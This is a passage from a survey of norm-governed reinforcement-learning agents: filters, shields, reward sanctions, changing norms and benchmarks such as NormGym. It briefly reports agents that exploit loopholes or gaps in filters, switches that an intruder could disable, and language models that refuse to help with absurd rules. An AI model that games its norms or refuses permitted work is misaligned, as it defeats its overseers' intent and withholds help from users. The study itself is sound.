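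Unexpected conduct sometimes reflects a valid reading of an unclear rule rather than exploitation. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined the written policies that agents must follow in tests of airline and retail customer service, and found 17 loopholes where the test unfairly marked such an action as an error. The remedy is to tighten the policy or accept several answers.

An agent can also defeat a rule's purpose by applying it too literally. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of language models that refuse to help people get around unjust or absurd rules, gives the example of a park that bans vehicles. A child's motorised wheelchair may violate the wording of the ban but not its purpose. An evaluator that treated every exception with suspicion would more often make mistakes like excluding the wheelchair.

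The study with the gold rings describes a loophole-exploiting agent as one that interprets the same statement differently depending on the conditions, which suggests a way to tell exploitation from an honest reading. Researchers could test the taxi this way by training a second one for which fast moves save nothing. If only the first taxi waits for the evening, it is probably waiting for the excuse to speed. This test needs no list of goals, but it would help less with the energy controller, which might share energy both to help its neighbours and to be allowed to buy more.

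## Norms that change during or after training

When designers find that an agent exploits an exception to a norm, the obvious response is to rewrite the norm. Laws and customs also change for other reasons. Whether a new norm changes the agent's conduct depends on which parts of the agent use the norm store, and when. In some designs, agents also write norms to the store.

### RAWL·E's three modules

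Agents that share an environment can develop norms without a human writing them, but if each agent pursues only its own interest, the resulting norms may let stronger agents exploit weaker ones. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, also warn against agents that just copy what others do, since a common practice can be wrong. Their RAWL·E agents follow *maximin*, a principle from the philosopher John Rawls that gives priority to whoever is worst off.

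Each agent has an ethics module, a learner and a norms module. After every action, the ethics module goes through three steps:

1. It takes the well-being of every agent before and after the action.
2. It finds the lowest value at each time.
3. It outputs a sanction F, which is +ξ if the lowest value rose, 0 if it stayed the same and −ξ if it fell.

The learner, a DQN, adds the sanction to the task reward, r′ = r + F, and trains on the sum.

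In the experiments, ξ was 0.4 and the penalty followed a different rule. An agent lost 0.4 only if it could have raised the lowest well-being but did something else. This seems fairer because health declines at every step, so the original rule would often punish agents for a decline they couldn't prevent.

The norms module records *behaviours*, each of which pairs a condition with an action, such as "if you have no berries, move". It works as follows:

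1. It searches the agent's *behaviour base* for the condition and action that just occurred.
2. If it finds the pair, it updates the behaviour's fitness. Otherwise, it adds a new behaviour.
3. Every ten steps, it deletes the least fit behaviours if the base has grown too large.
4. It compares the behaviour base with the *norm base* that all the agents share. A behaviour becomes a norm when 90% of the agents have adopted it.

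The fitness of a behaviour is

τ = n · r′ · λ^η

where n is the number of times the agent has used it, r′ is the reward including the sanction, η is the behaviour's age and λ is a decay rate. With λ = 0.95, a behaviour used 20 times for a reward of 0.9 has a fitness of 18 at first and about 10.8 ten steps later.

In the published algorithms, neither the ethics module nor the learner reads the norm base. It only records what the agents do, so deleting the norm "throw berries to a hungry neighbour" would not stop them from throwing berries. In other designs, the norm store determines what an agent may do. GRACE's store also grows with experience, through an adviser's corrections, but its evaluator checks the store before each action.

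### The harvest experiments

Woodgate and colleagues tested groups of four agents that gather berries on a grid for up to 50 steps. An agent can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent, and it dies if its health reaches zero. In the "capabilities" version, tall agents can see only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the "allotment" version, each agent has its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. Well-being measures how long an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries.

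The baseline agents had the same kind of learner but no ethics module. Both kinds of agent earned 0.5 for throwing a berry. To keep the sanctions from simply giving RAWL·E agents more reward, the researchers lowered their reward for finding or eating a berry from 1.0 to 0.8. The immediate rewards then compare as follows:

| Action | Baseline | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Eat a berry when the agent could have helped the worst-off | 1.0 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
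| Throw a berry that raises the lowest well-being | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |

A baseline agent gets a smaller reward for helping than for eating, while a RAWL·E agent gets more than twice as much for helping as for eating. Part of this difference comes from the RAWL·E agent's lower reward for eating. The experiments can't separate the effect of the lower rewards from that of the ethics module, because no group had the lower rewards without the module.

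The next table gives averages over 2,000 episodes. The Gini index measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one agent has everything).

| Measure | Capabilities, baseline | Capabilities, RAWL·E | Allotment, baseline | Allotment, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
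| Fewest berries eaten by one agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Length of episode | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |
| Uses of cooperative norms | 14.61 | 26.58 | 26.32 | 41.94 |

The lowest well-being, which is also the quantity that the sanction rewards, rose by about a third in one version and by half in the other. But the number of berries eaten by the worst-fed agent did not differ significantly. Well-being counts berries in an agent's bag, so a thrown berry improves the score even if nobody eats it.

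The published settings are also inconsistent. Agents start with 5 health and lose 0.01 per step, so none could die within 50 steps, yet many episodes ended early because all the agents had died.

The cooperative norms were rules for throwing berries, such as "if your health is high, you have some berries and your neighbour is badly off, throw". RAWL·E agents used such norms more often, and their norms were more general. In the capabilities version, one norm was "if your health is high, throw", which omits the neighbour's need. The 90% test also counts merely convenient behaviours as norms, such as "if you have no berries, move", although an agent that stood still would wrong nobody.

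### Later work on emerging norms

*Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) replaces the single principle with three. Its PriENE agents receive one sanction for the change in total well-being (utilitarianism), one for the change in the lowest well-being (maximin) and one for the change in inequality (egalitarianism). The learner adds the average of the three to its reward. Suppose each sanction has a size of 1, and an action raises the best-off agent's well-being by more than it lowers the worst-off agent's. Total well-being rises, but the lowest well-being falls and inequality grows, so the average sanction is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3.

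The experiments compared PriENE with groups that followed a single principle, in a harvest where each agent could collect berries of only one colour. The figures are averages for episodes of up to 200 steps.

| Group | Inequality (Gini) | Fewest berries | Total berries | Length of episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism (no sanctions) | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
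| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

PriENE ranked first or second on all four measures. Maximin alone hardly helped the agent with the fewest berries, which fits the weak result for berries eaten in the RAWL·E experiments. The results are preliminary, and the study leaves the influence of social norms to future work.

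An agent that joins a community faces a different problem, because it has to discover norms that already exist. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether AI agents can infer what a community permits from its members' behaviour and sanctions. Strong models largely followed norms when told them but struggled to infer them, and further training helped only modestly. This favours norm stores that people can read, since a newcomer could then receive the norms directly. The norms in *NormGym* never change, so it doesn't test whether agents can notice a change.

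### Editing the norms of a trained agent

A run-time filter checks the norm store before every action, so a new rule takes effect at the next step. An agent that learned from penalties relies only on its policy once training ends. If somebody changes the store, the agent behaves the same way until new verdicts change its estimates.

Retraining takes minutes for Alcaraz's taxi but thousands of processor hours for the Pac-Man agents that need a search for suitable penalties. A new norm can require a new search even if the old norms stay the same, because all the penalties are traded off against each other in one sum. Developers would also have to test the new policy.

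*Follow the STARs* (2025) draws the same contrast between policies with built-in specifications, which developers must recompute after a change, and shields that act at run time. But many shields also require a long computation for one fixed rule. According to *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), earlier work had not addressed yes-or-no safety rules that change. The paper develops shields that can adapt to them.

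Another option is to let the agent keep learning. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) presents two algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM, for rewards that change as a society's ethics change. Both algorithms combine a table of Q-values with self-organising maps, which group similar situations and actions. In a simulated neighbourhood that shares energy, the agents adapted to new reward functions. However, an agent that learns about a new norm only from its rewards may have to break the norm before it learns to obey it.

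### Why a filtered policy can get stuck

A filter can enforce a new rule perfectly while the policy behind it becomes useless. Suppose a driverless taxi is at a junction, and its destination is two steps away through a market street to the east or six steps away by a ring road to the west. Arriving earns 100 points, there are no other rewards, and the discount factor is 0.9. The taxi learned its Q-values while both routes were legal:

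- Going east is worth 100 × 0.9 = 90.
- Stopping is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, because the taxi can still go east afterwards.
- Going west is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 90 = 72.9, because the taxi can turn round and use the market street. Continuing on the ring road would be worth only 100 × 0.9⁵, or about 59.

The city then bans taxis from the market street. The filter removes "east", and the policy picks the best remaining action, which is to stop. Nothing has changed at the next step, so the taxi keeps stopping, which obeys the ban but means it never arrives.

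Forbidding the taxi to stop wouldn't help. It would go one step west, then turn back, because turning back is worth 81 there and continuing is worth 65.6. It would repeat this until somebody intervened. The estimates for stopping and going west are too high because they still include the chance of using the banned street. Retraining under the ban lowers them to about 53 and 59, and the taxi takes the ring road.

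The Pac-Man agent that stood still in front of a forbidden power pellet had the same problem. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that an agent could avoid this by learning its task and its ethical behaviour together. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in control engineering called "chattering", in which a policy that does not account for its filter keeps proposing unsafe actions and the filter keeps overriding them.

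### Training with the filter switched on

Oh and colleagues prove that filtering need not reduce performance if the policy trains and operates with the same filter φ. The filter has to meet two conditions in every state s from which the agent can stay safe for ever:

1. φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever action a the policy proposes.
2. φ(s, a) = a if the proposed action is already safe.

As with a shield, an action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in a safe state. The learner treats the filter as part of the environment, so the best policy it can learn, once filtered, earns as much reward as the best safe policy. In simulated control tasks, the filtered agents committed no violations during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered agents.

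*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports a similar benefit for robots, whose policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides when they train with the filter they will later use.

The proof requires a fixed filter. A new norm creates a new filter, so the guarantee does not apply again until the policy has trained with the new one. The filter must also have no gaps, because a policy that trains with it can learn to exploit them, as Neufeld's Pac-Man did at the power pellet.

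Removing a norm can also cause problems. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform badly without it. Even if the filter stays, the agent may not take an action that the filter now allows. Suppose the taxi retrained under the ban, and the filter replaced every attempt to go east with a stop. The taxi would have learned a value of about 53 for "east", the same as for stopping. If the city then reopened the market street, the taxi would keep taking the ring road, which it values at 59.

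### Switches for norms the agent already knows

Alcaraz tested a partial remedy in π-NoCCHIO. The agent's input contains a switch with three settings for each norm:

- "On" puts the norm in force, even if an exception would normally defeat it.
- "Off" treats the norm as defeated.
- "None" leaves the decision to the judge.

During training, a program changes the switches at random, and the agent receives verdicts that match the settings. The agent can therefore learn what to do under each setting, and an operator can later change its behavior by resetting the switches, without retraining it.

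The test, Taxi-C, used the norm against speeding, which has an exception for a taxi that is running late. With a probability of 10%, the program put the norm in force even when the exception applied. Alcaraz concludes from traces of the trained taxi's behaviour that it performed its task optimally and complied with the norms, including when the program overrode the exception. Alcaraz doesn't report how often the trained taxi complied after an override. The test also covered only one norm and only the "on" setting, so it doesn't show how the taxi would respond if an operator suspended a norm.

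The main limit is that engineers cannot add a norm that was absent from training. The taxi has no switch for a ban on the market street, and if an engineer added one, the taxi would not have learned how to respond to it. The number of possible settings also grows quickly, from 27 with three norms to 59,049 with ten. A learner that stores a separate estimate for every state could not try them all.

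Switches also create a security risk, because an intruder could turn norms off. Alcaraz suggests leaving out the switches for the most sensitive norms, but then the operator can't change those norms without retraining.

### A separate estimate for each norm

A related method keeps a separate Q-function for every norm. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains that the earlier normative restraining bolt, which punishes violations, needed retraining whenever the norms changed. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, have the agent choose the action with the highest value of

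Q_R(s, a) + Σ rᵢ fᵢ(t) Qᵢ(s, a)

Q_R estimates the task reward, and Qᵢ estimates future violations of norm i as a negative number. The weight rᵢ is the penalty for one violation, and fᵢ(t) is 1 if the norm is in force at time t and 0 otherwise.

In one test, a merchant was forbidden to cut wood. After 15 steps, a permission took effect that let the merchant cut wood if it had none. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut wood at the second, and obeyed the ban from then on.

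Like the switches, this method covers only norms that the agent has already learned. Calculating the penalties is slow, and took about two and a half hours for two norms in a small grid world. Suspending a norm may require new penalties, but developers don't have to repeat the slowest part of the calculation.

The formula is also limited because each Q-function assumes that the agent will later follow the policy it learned during training. If developers lifted the ban on cutting wood, the merchant would probably cut wood at any tree it passed. But it might not detour to reach one, because its estimate for the detour assumes that it will leave the tree alone. A taxi with switches can avoid this problem because it learns separate estimates for each setting.

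### Measuring the mismatch

Counting violations doesn't reveal a mismatch between the policy and the norms. The taxi at the junction has a perfect record with the old policy and with the retrained one:

| Measurement | Old policy, no ban | Old policy, ban and filter | Retrained policy, ban and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted reward from the junction | 90 | 0 | 59 |
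| Steps at which the filter blocks the policy's first choice | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The reward alone shows that something is wrong, but not the cause. Comparison with the retrained policy shows that the ban itself accounts for 31 of the 90 points lost, because the legal route is longer, and the mismatch accounts for the other 59.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* compared two agents in the tiny Pac-Man maze, using the same norms and the same filter for both. The agent that had also learned from verdicts won nearly twice as many games as the one trained only on the task reward. No such comparison exists for the larger maze with forbidden power pellets, and Neufeld and colleagues don't say how many games Pac-Man lost there by standing still. Counting long runs of steps in which Pac-Man stayed in one cell would give a rough estimate.

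When developers relax a norm, they can't use the share of blocked actions to tell whether the agent has adapted. The taxi that ignores the reopened market street, for example, never proposes a forbidden action. Developers would have to check how often the agent uses the newly legal actions, and whether a retrained agent uses them more. For an agent with switches, they could start it many times from the same state under each setting and compare its violations and rewards.

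A retrained policy is the best standard of comparison, but producing one requires the retraining that the filter was supposed to avoid. The share of actions that the filter blocks is much easier to measure, because the filter can record it during normal operation. Developers could track this share after every change that tightens a norm and retrain the policy if it stays high.

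## How the designs compare

The table compares these architectures on the same criteria. "People" means that someone writes the norms by hand, and "Pac-Man" means a maze with two ghosts.

| Design | When the verdict acts | Who supplies the norms | New norms without retraining? | At a dead end | Guarantee and its assumptions | Hardest setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | before each use of force | people | yes | does not attack | no attack breaks a stored prohibition, if the robot's data are correct | simulation |
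| Ethical layer | before each action | designers, as a scoring formula | yes | takes the best-scoring option | none | small robots in an arena |
| Normative supervisor | before each action | people | yes | takes the least bad action | forbidden actions only when no other is left, if the facts are correct | Pac-Man |
| Shields | before each action | people | usually needs a new shield | avoids it in advance | lasting safety, if the model is correct | simulated moon landing |
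| SLEEC@run.time | during operation | people | yes | nested exceptions select a duty | none, but correct in 750 tests | wheeled robot with simulated sensor readings |
| GRACE and the reason-based agents | before each action | an adviser, through corrections | yes | picks a duty at random or leaves the choice to the neural network | conduct fits the stored reasons, if the agent classifies actions correctly | 9-by-9 grid with three bridges |
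| Artificial conscience | at each choice of action | people who label examples | needs a new classifier | takes the best action after penalties | none | text games |
| Springdrift | before each action | the operator | yes, after a restart | refuses or revises the action | same input to the rules, same verdict | 23-day trial of a language-model agent |
| Norm-guided learning | during training | people | no | treats all violations alike | fewest violations, if training finds the best policy | Pac-Man |
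| Normative restraining bolt | during training | people | only norms it has already learned | accepts the smallest penalty | respects the ranking of norms, if someone can calculate the penalties | Pac-Man, played from images |
| Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' weighted rewards | during training | people, as ranked rewards | no | follows the ranking | every optimal policy respects the ranking, if any policy can | simulated vehicle with three values |
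| π-NoCCHIO | during training | stakeholders, as arguments | only switches for learned norms | commits the fewest expected violations | none | 10-by-10 taxi grid |
| RAWL·E | during training | the agents develop them | no | no penalty if the agent could not help | none | four agents gathering berries |
| Policy orchestration | during training and when switching policies | demonstrators | no | the constraint policy may take over too late | none | Pac-Man |
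| Svegliato and colleagues' planner | before the agent starts | people | needs a new plan | avoids it or finds no acceptable policy | best policy that meets the constraint, if the model is correct | simulated city driving |
| Values trained into the model | during training | developers | no | the model decides | none | language models that use software tools |

Each design fails to do at least one of three things: adopt new norms immediately, avoid dead ends, or work without a correct model of the environment. Most run-time filters don't avoid dead ends, agents that learn from verdicts need retraining when norms change, and shields and planners need a correct model. Neufeld suggests combining a filter with training on verdicts, so that the filter enforces a new norm while the policy is retrained.

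None of the designs for language models guarantees anything about the agent's conduct as a whole, since Springdrift's guarantee covers only its rules.

### What the published studies cover

Vishwanath and colleagues searched seven databases for work that combines reinforcement learning with machine ethics and got 605 results. They kept 62 papers according to their introduction, but 48 according to their selection diagram. Although they revised the review in September 2025, it covers only work published before 4 January 2024, so it leaves out GRACE, π-NoCCHIO and the normative restraining bolt.

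The next table counts the papers in each of the review's categories. Some papers appear in more than one.

| Sorted by | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Ethical basis | values of human experts 13, duties or rules 12, consequences 11, virtue 4, unspecified 5 |
| Learning method | standard reinforcement learning 14, several objectives 13, learning rewards from behaviour 7, constrained or safe learning 3, partly hidden states 2, other 5 |
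| Test setting | movement with conflicting goals or values 10, sharing resources 7, forbidden or preferred states 6, sophisticated simulations 2, other 10 |

The first row is weak evidence of what the designers believed, because most of the papers don't state an ethical theory and the reviewers had to assign one. They counted a paper as duty-based if its norms were written down, and as consequentialist otherwise.

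Only two of the reviewed papers used sophisticated simulations, one of an electricity grid and one of a financial market. Four papers, all by the same team, used a "public civility game", in which rubbish blocks an agent's way and the agent should put it in a bin instead of throwing it at others. The reviewers found it hard to see some of the grid worlds with forbidden areas as tests of ethics, because they could equally test safety or preference learning.

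The reviewers found that the field lacks shared benchmarks and that few papers specify whether the developer, the user or an expert decided what counts as right for the agent. They warn against "anecdotal ethics", which means building methods around the developers' own moral sensitivities. They advise researchers to accept that constrained and multi-objective learning can produce much ethical behaviour, and to concentrate on how to represent ethics. But choosing between representations requires direct comparisons, which the reviewers found to be rare.

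### Designs tested on the same task

Neufeld's dissertation contains several such comparisons. In the first, each agent played 1,000 games in the larger Pac-Man maze. All but the first agent were banned from eating ghosts during training, play or both.

| Training | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | no | 90.9% | 1608 | 1,740 |
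| Task reward only | yes | 90.7% | 1210 | 43 |
| Task reward, with the filter on | no | 93.2% | 1551 | 1,531 |
| Task reward, with the filter on | yes | 90.7% | 1210 | 42 |
| Norm-guided | no | 91.9% | 1228 | 34 |
| Norm-guided | yes | 90.4% | 1204 | 21 |

Neufeld concludes that norm-guided training works better than the filter alone. The evidence is weak, because a difference of nine ghosts is about what chance would produce if the violations are roughly independent. The norm-guided agent also trained for 300 games, compared with 250 for the filtered one. The advantage of combining the two is clearer.

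Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that methods which encode duties as constraints or shields do not cultivate lasting habits. The third row bears on this objection. Once the filter was removed, the agent that had trained with it ate nearly as many ghosts as an unrestricted agent. In the tiny maze, it ate 0.478 per game. Neufeld explains that this agent had never tried the forbidden moves, so their Q-values were still at the initial value of zero. When all the permitted moves had negative values, a forbidden move ranked higher.

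However, the norm-guided agent learned from the same written rule and followed it almost perfectly without a filter. The objection therefore applies to filters but not to rules that also shape what the agent learns.

Ghasemi and Crowley criticize single-reward methods on different grounds. They argue that using a single reward hides trade-offs between moral considerations and encourages agents to exploit the measure. They propose agents that learn virtue-like habits from imperfect exemplars while keeping conflicting values separate.

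Neufeld's second comparison uses the merchant who should avoid dangerous areas and, if attacked in one, give up the goods instead of fighting. The first dangerous area is unavoidable. The designs handled it differently:

- An agent constrained by formulas in temporal logic failed to follow the duty to give up the goods.
- With a run-time filter, the merchant gave up its goods and then went around the second area.
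- The norm-guided merchant also went around the second area, but it fought in the first. Fighting and surrendering received the same penalty, and fighting paid better.
- A norm-guided merchant that also counted the violations each action caused gave up its goods.

On another map, the merchant could either enter one dangerous area or go around it and then have to cross two others. The version that counted violations entered the first area, committing one violation instead of two. A filter would have forbidden that step and led the merchant into the worse route. However, an action that the agent never tried in training looks compliant to the counting version because its count is zero. Neufeld also found no way to use this version in the larger Pac-Man maze.

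The comparison by Neufeld and colleagues in 2026 is less direct, because they took the planning methods' results from an earlier paper. In the vegan game, their DQN agent won 93% of games with an average score of 869. OFTEN-DeepRL won 89% and scored 825, and policy fixes won 88% and scored 793. The restraining bolt needed more training steps, but each step was much quicker.

They also compare their results with earlier ones from the larger maze, where ghosts are easier to avoid. A fairer measure is how much each method reduced violations. The restraining bolt cut the DQN agent's ghost-eating by 99.8% in the smaller maze, and the filter cut ghost-eating by 97.5% in the larger one. This measure still reflects differences in the learners as well as the ethical designs, since the newer agents used neural networks and the older ones did not.

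### Whether a design has its own moral standard

These experiments measure compliance with a norm. Knoks and Slavkovik ask the more basic question of what entitles anyone to call an agent's conduct moral. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what all normative domains, such as morality, law and self-interest, have in common. One action can be legally right, good for the agent and morally wrong, so a word like "right" needs a standard from a particular domain.

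In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function sets a standard of self-interest. An action is right for the agent if it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward. By analogy, Knoks and Slavkovik say that a moral standard requires a separate moral reward function. Conduct is then moral insofar as it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward under that function.

They also favour designs that can explain an overall verdict by the reasons for and against it. Suppose you promised to have dinner with a friend but missed it to save a drowning child. Saving the child was right overall, but your promise was still a reason to go, and it explains why you owe your friend an apology. A single moral reward allows for only one kind of reason, so it can't represent this well.

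Knoks and Slavkovik apply these ideas to three designs. The first comes from a 2016 paper by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, which includes a deliberately odd problem called "Cake or Death". An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. If baking is ethical, it earns 1 for baking. If killing is ethical, it earns 3 for killing. It can also ask a companion which is right. If both possibilities are equally likely, a wrong guess earns nothing and asking is free, the agent's options are worth:

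- Bake at once: ½ × 1 = 0.5
- Kill at once: ½ × 3 = 1.5
- Ask first, then act: ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

The agent therefore learns to ask. Knoks and Slavkovik credit the design with a "true" ethical utility function, which makes moral terms meaningful. But under that function, killing three people is the best action in one state. They add that the agent's policy is moral only incidentally, because it maximises expected reward rather than moral reward, and that the agent's only goal is to act morally.

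Abel and colleagues could answer that an agent which doesn't know the true moral reward can do no better than maximise its expected value. This seems a good reply to the charge that the agent is moral only by accident. They could also say that a sensible designer would have the agent treat killing as very unlikely to be right. That helps less, because asking the companion first remains the best policy however low that probability is. The agent would still kill if the companion told it to, so its safety depends on the companion.

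The second design is Noothigattu and colleagues' policy orchestration. It infers four weights from demonstrations, and these weights mix the task with ethics, so Knoks and Slavkovik find no principled basis for calling any of the agent's behaviour moral or immoral. They consider it a strength that the agent has a goal besides acting morally.

Noothigattu and colleagues could reply that they impose constraints and do not need a theory of morality, though their paper's title refers to "ethical values". They could also use only the weight for eating ghosts as the moral reward. But someone would then have to decide which of the four weights is the moral one, and the method was meant to learn the norm without anyone stating it.

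Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' weighted rewards do best, because each value has its own reward function. This gives moral terms a basis and allows for several kinds of moral reason. Knoks and Slavkovik have two objections:

- The ranking of values is the same in every situation. A child's life outweighs a dinner, but another promise might outweigh a small benefit to the child.
- The agent's own task, "achievement", counts as an ethical value. It can never rank first, but it can rank above other values, and the agent will then sometimes put its task before morality.

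A designer can easily fix the second problem by ranking achievement last. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues could also argue that some tasks, such as driving an ambulance, have moral weight. A designer could meet the first objection by splitting a value into finer ones, such as "keep serious promises" and "keep trivial promises", and ranking them separately, but would then have to anticipate the situations in which the order changes.

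Knoks and Slavkovik say that their criterion should not be decisive. It tests the form of a design, so a function that rewarded cruelty would pass. They also set aside designs, such as the normative supervisor, that start from norms people have stipulated to be moral. Such designs have a clear standard of compliance, but whether complying is moral depends entirely on the stipulation.

### From mazes to robots

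Pac-Man is much easier to govern than a robot. Neufeld could prove that vegan Pac-Man has two kinds of dead end, but nobody could list every dead end in city traffic. The game also provides exact facts. Neufeld and colleagues warn that if a learned system supplied them instead, its errors would cause missed and unwarranted penalties, which would slow training and make the policy worse. If an agent committed one violation in 1,000 steps and the system wrongly reported a violation in 1% of the others, the agent would receive about ten unwarranted penalties for each deserved one.

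The number of norms is another obstacle. The restraining bolt adds a small automaton for every norm, which multiplies the number of states the agent has to tell apart. If each automaton has two states, three norms multiply it by 8 and ten norms by 1,024. Neural networks ease this problem, and Neufeld and colleagues expect their search for penalties to work with more norms. But their Pac-Man agents followed at most three at once, and the researchers leave driving to future work.

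Robots also move through continuous space, while most formal methods need a finite set of states. *Follow the STARs* tested a shield on a simulated lunar lander whose policy touched down safely, but not always on the landing pad. The shield made the lander touch down on the pad. To state this requirement, the researchers divided the space into a grid. In general, such a guarantee holds for the real system only if positions within the same cell are similar enough to treat alike.

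### From mazes to language-model agents

*NormGym* (November 2026) gives the best indication of how these results carry over to language models. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a post office, where one of 50 hidden norms applies. The norms are arbitrary and govern things like which door to use or what shape a queue should have. Whenever anyone breaks the norm, a red cross appears on them. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm and then has to complete errands without breaking it, although the shortest route always does.

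| Agent | Errands completed without a violation | In an unfamiliar layout |
|---|---|---|
| DQN trained on penalties (two versions) | 8.0% and 12.7% | 2.0% for both |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Planner with the norm built in | 100% | 100% |

DQN did well with penalties in Pac-Man but badly here. One of the two versions completed every errand when trained without penalties, but its task success fell to 10.7% with them. This may be the same problem as in Pac-Man, where the agent stayed at its starting position. The comparison is somewhat unfair to penalty-based designs, because nobody searched for suitable penalties and each agent trained for only 1 million steps, compared with at least 2.5 million in Pac-Man.

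The language models learned mainly from their own violations and little from watching others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once kept a false belief about the norm even after seeing other agents contradict it 173 times without punishment. Further training on related exercises raised a small model's success on new norms from 0% to only 13.7%.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more than twice as often when told the norm, but it still failed in about 9% of cases. It reached 99.7% of its goals, so nearly all these failures were violations of the norm. A run-time filter could have blocked most of them, because a program can check each move in this world exactly.

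Such checks are much harder outside a grid. *NormGym*'s agents choose among five moves, and the program tracks everyone's position. A therapy assistant's evaluator has to determine whether a sentence reveals a secret or fails to address a risk. The advantage of stating norms explicitly is therefore more likely to carry over to such assistants than the near-perfect compliance of filtered Pac-Man agents.
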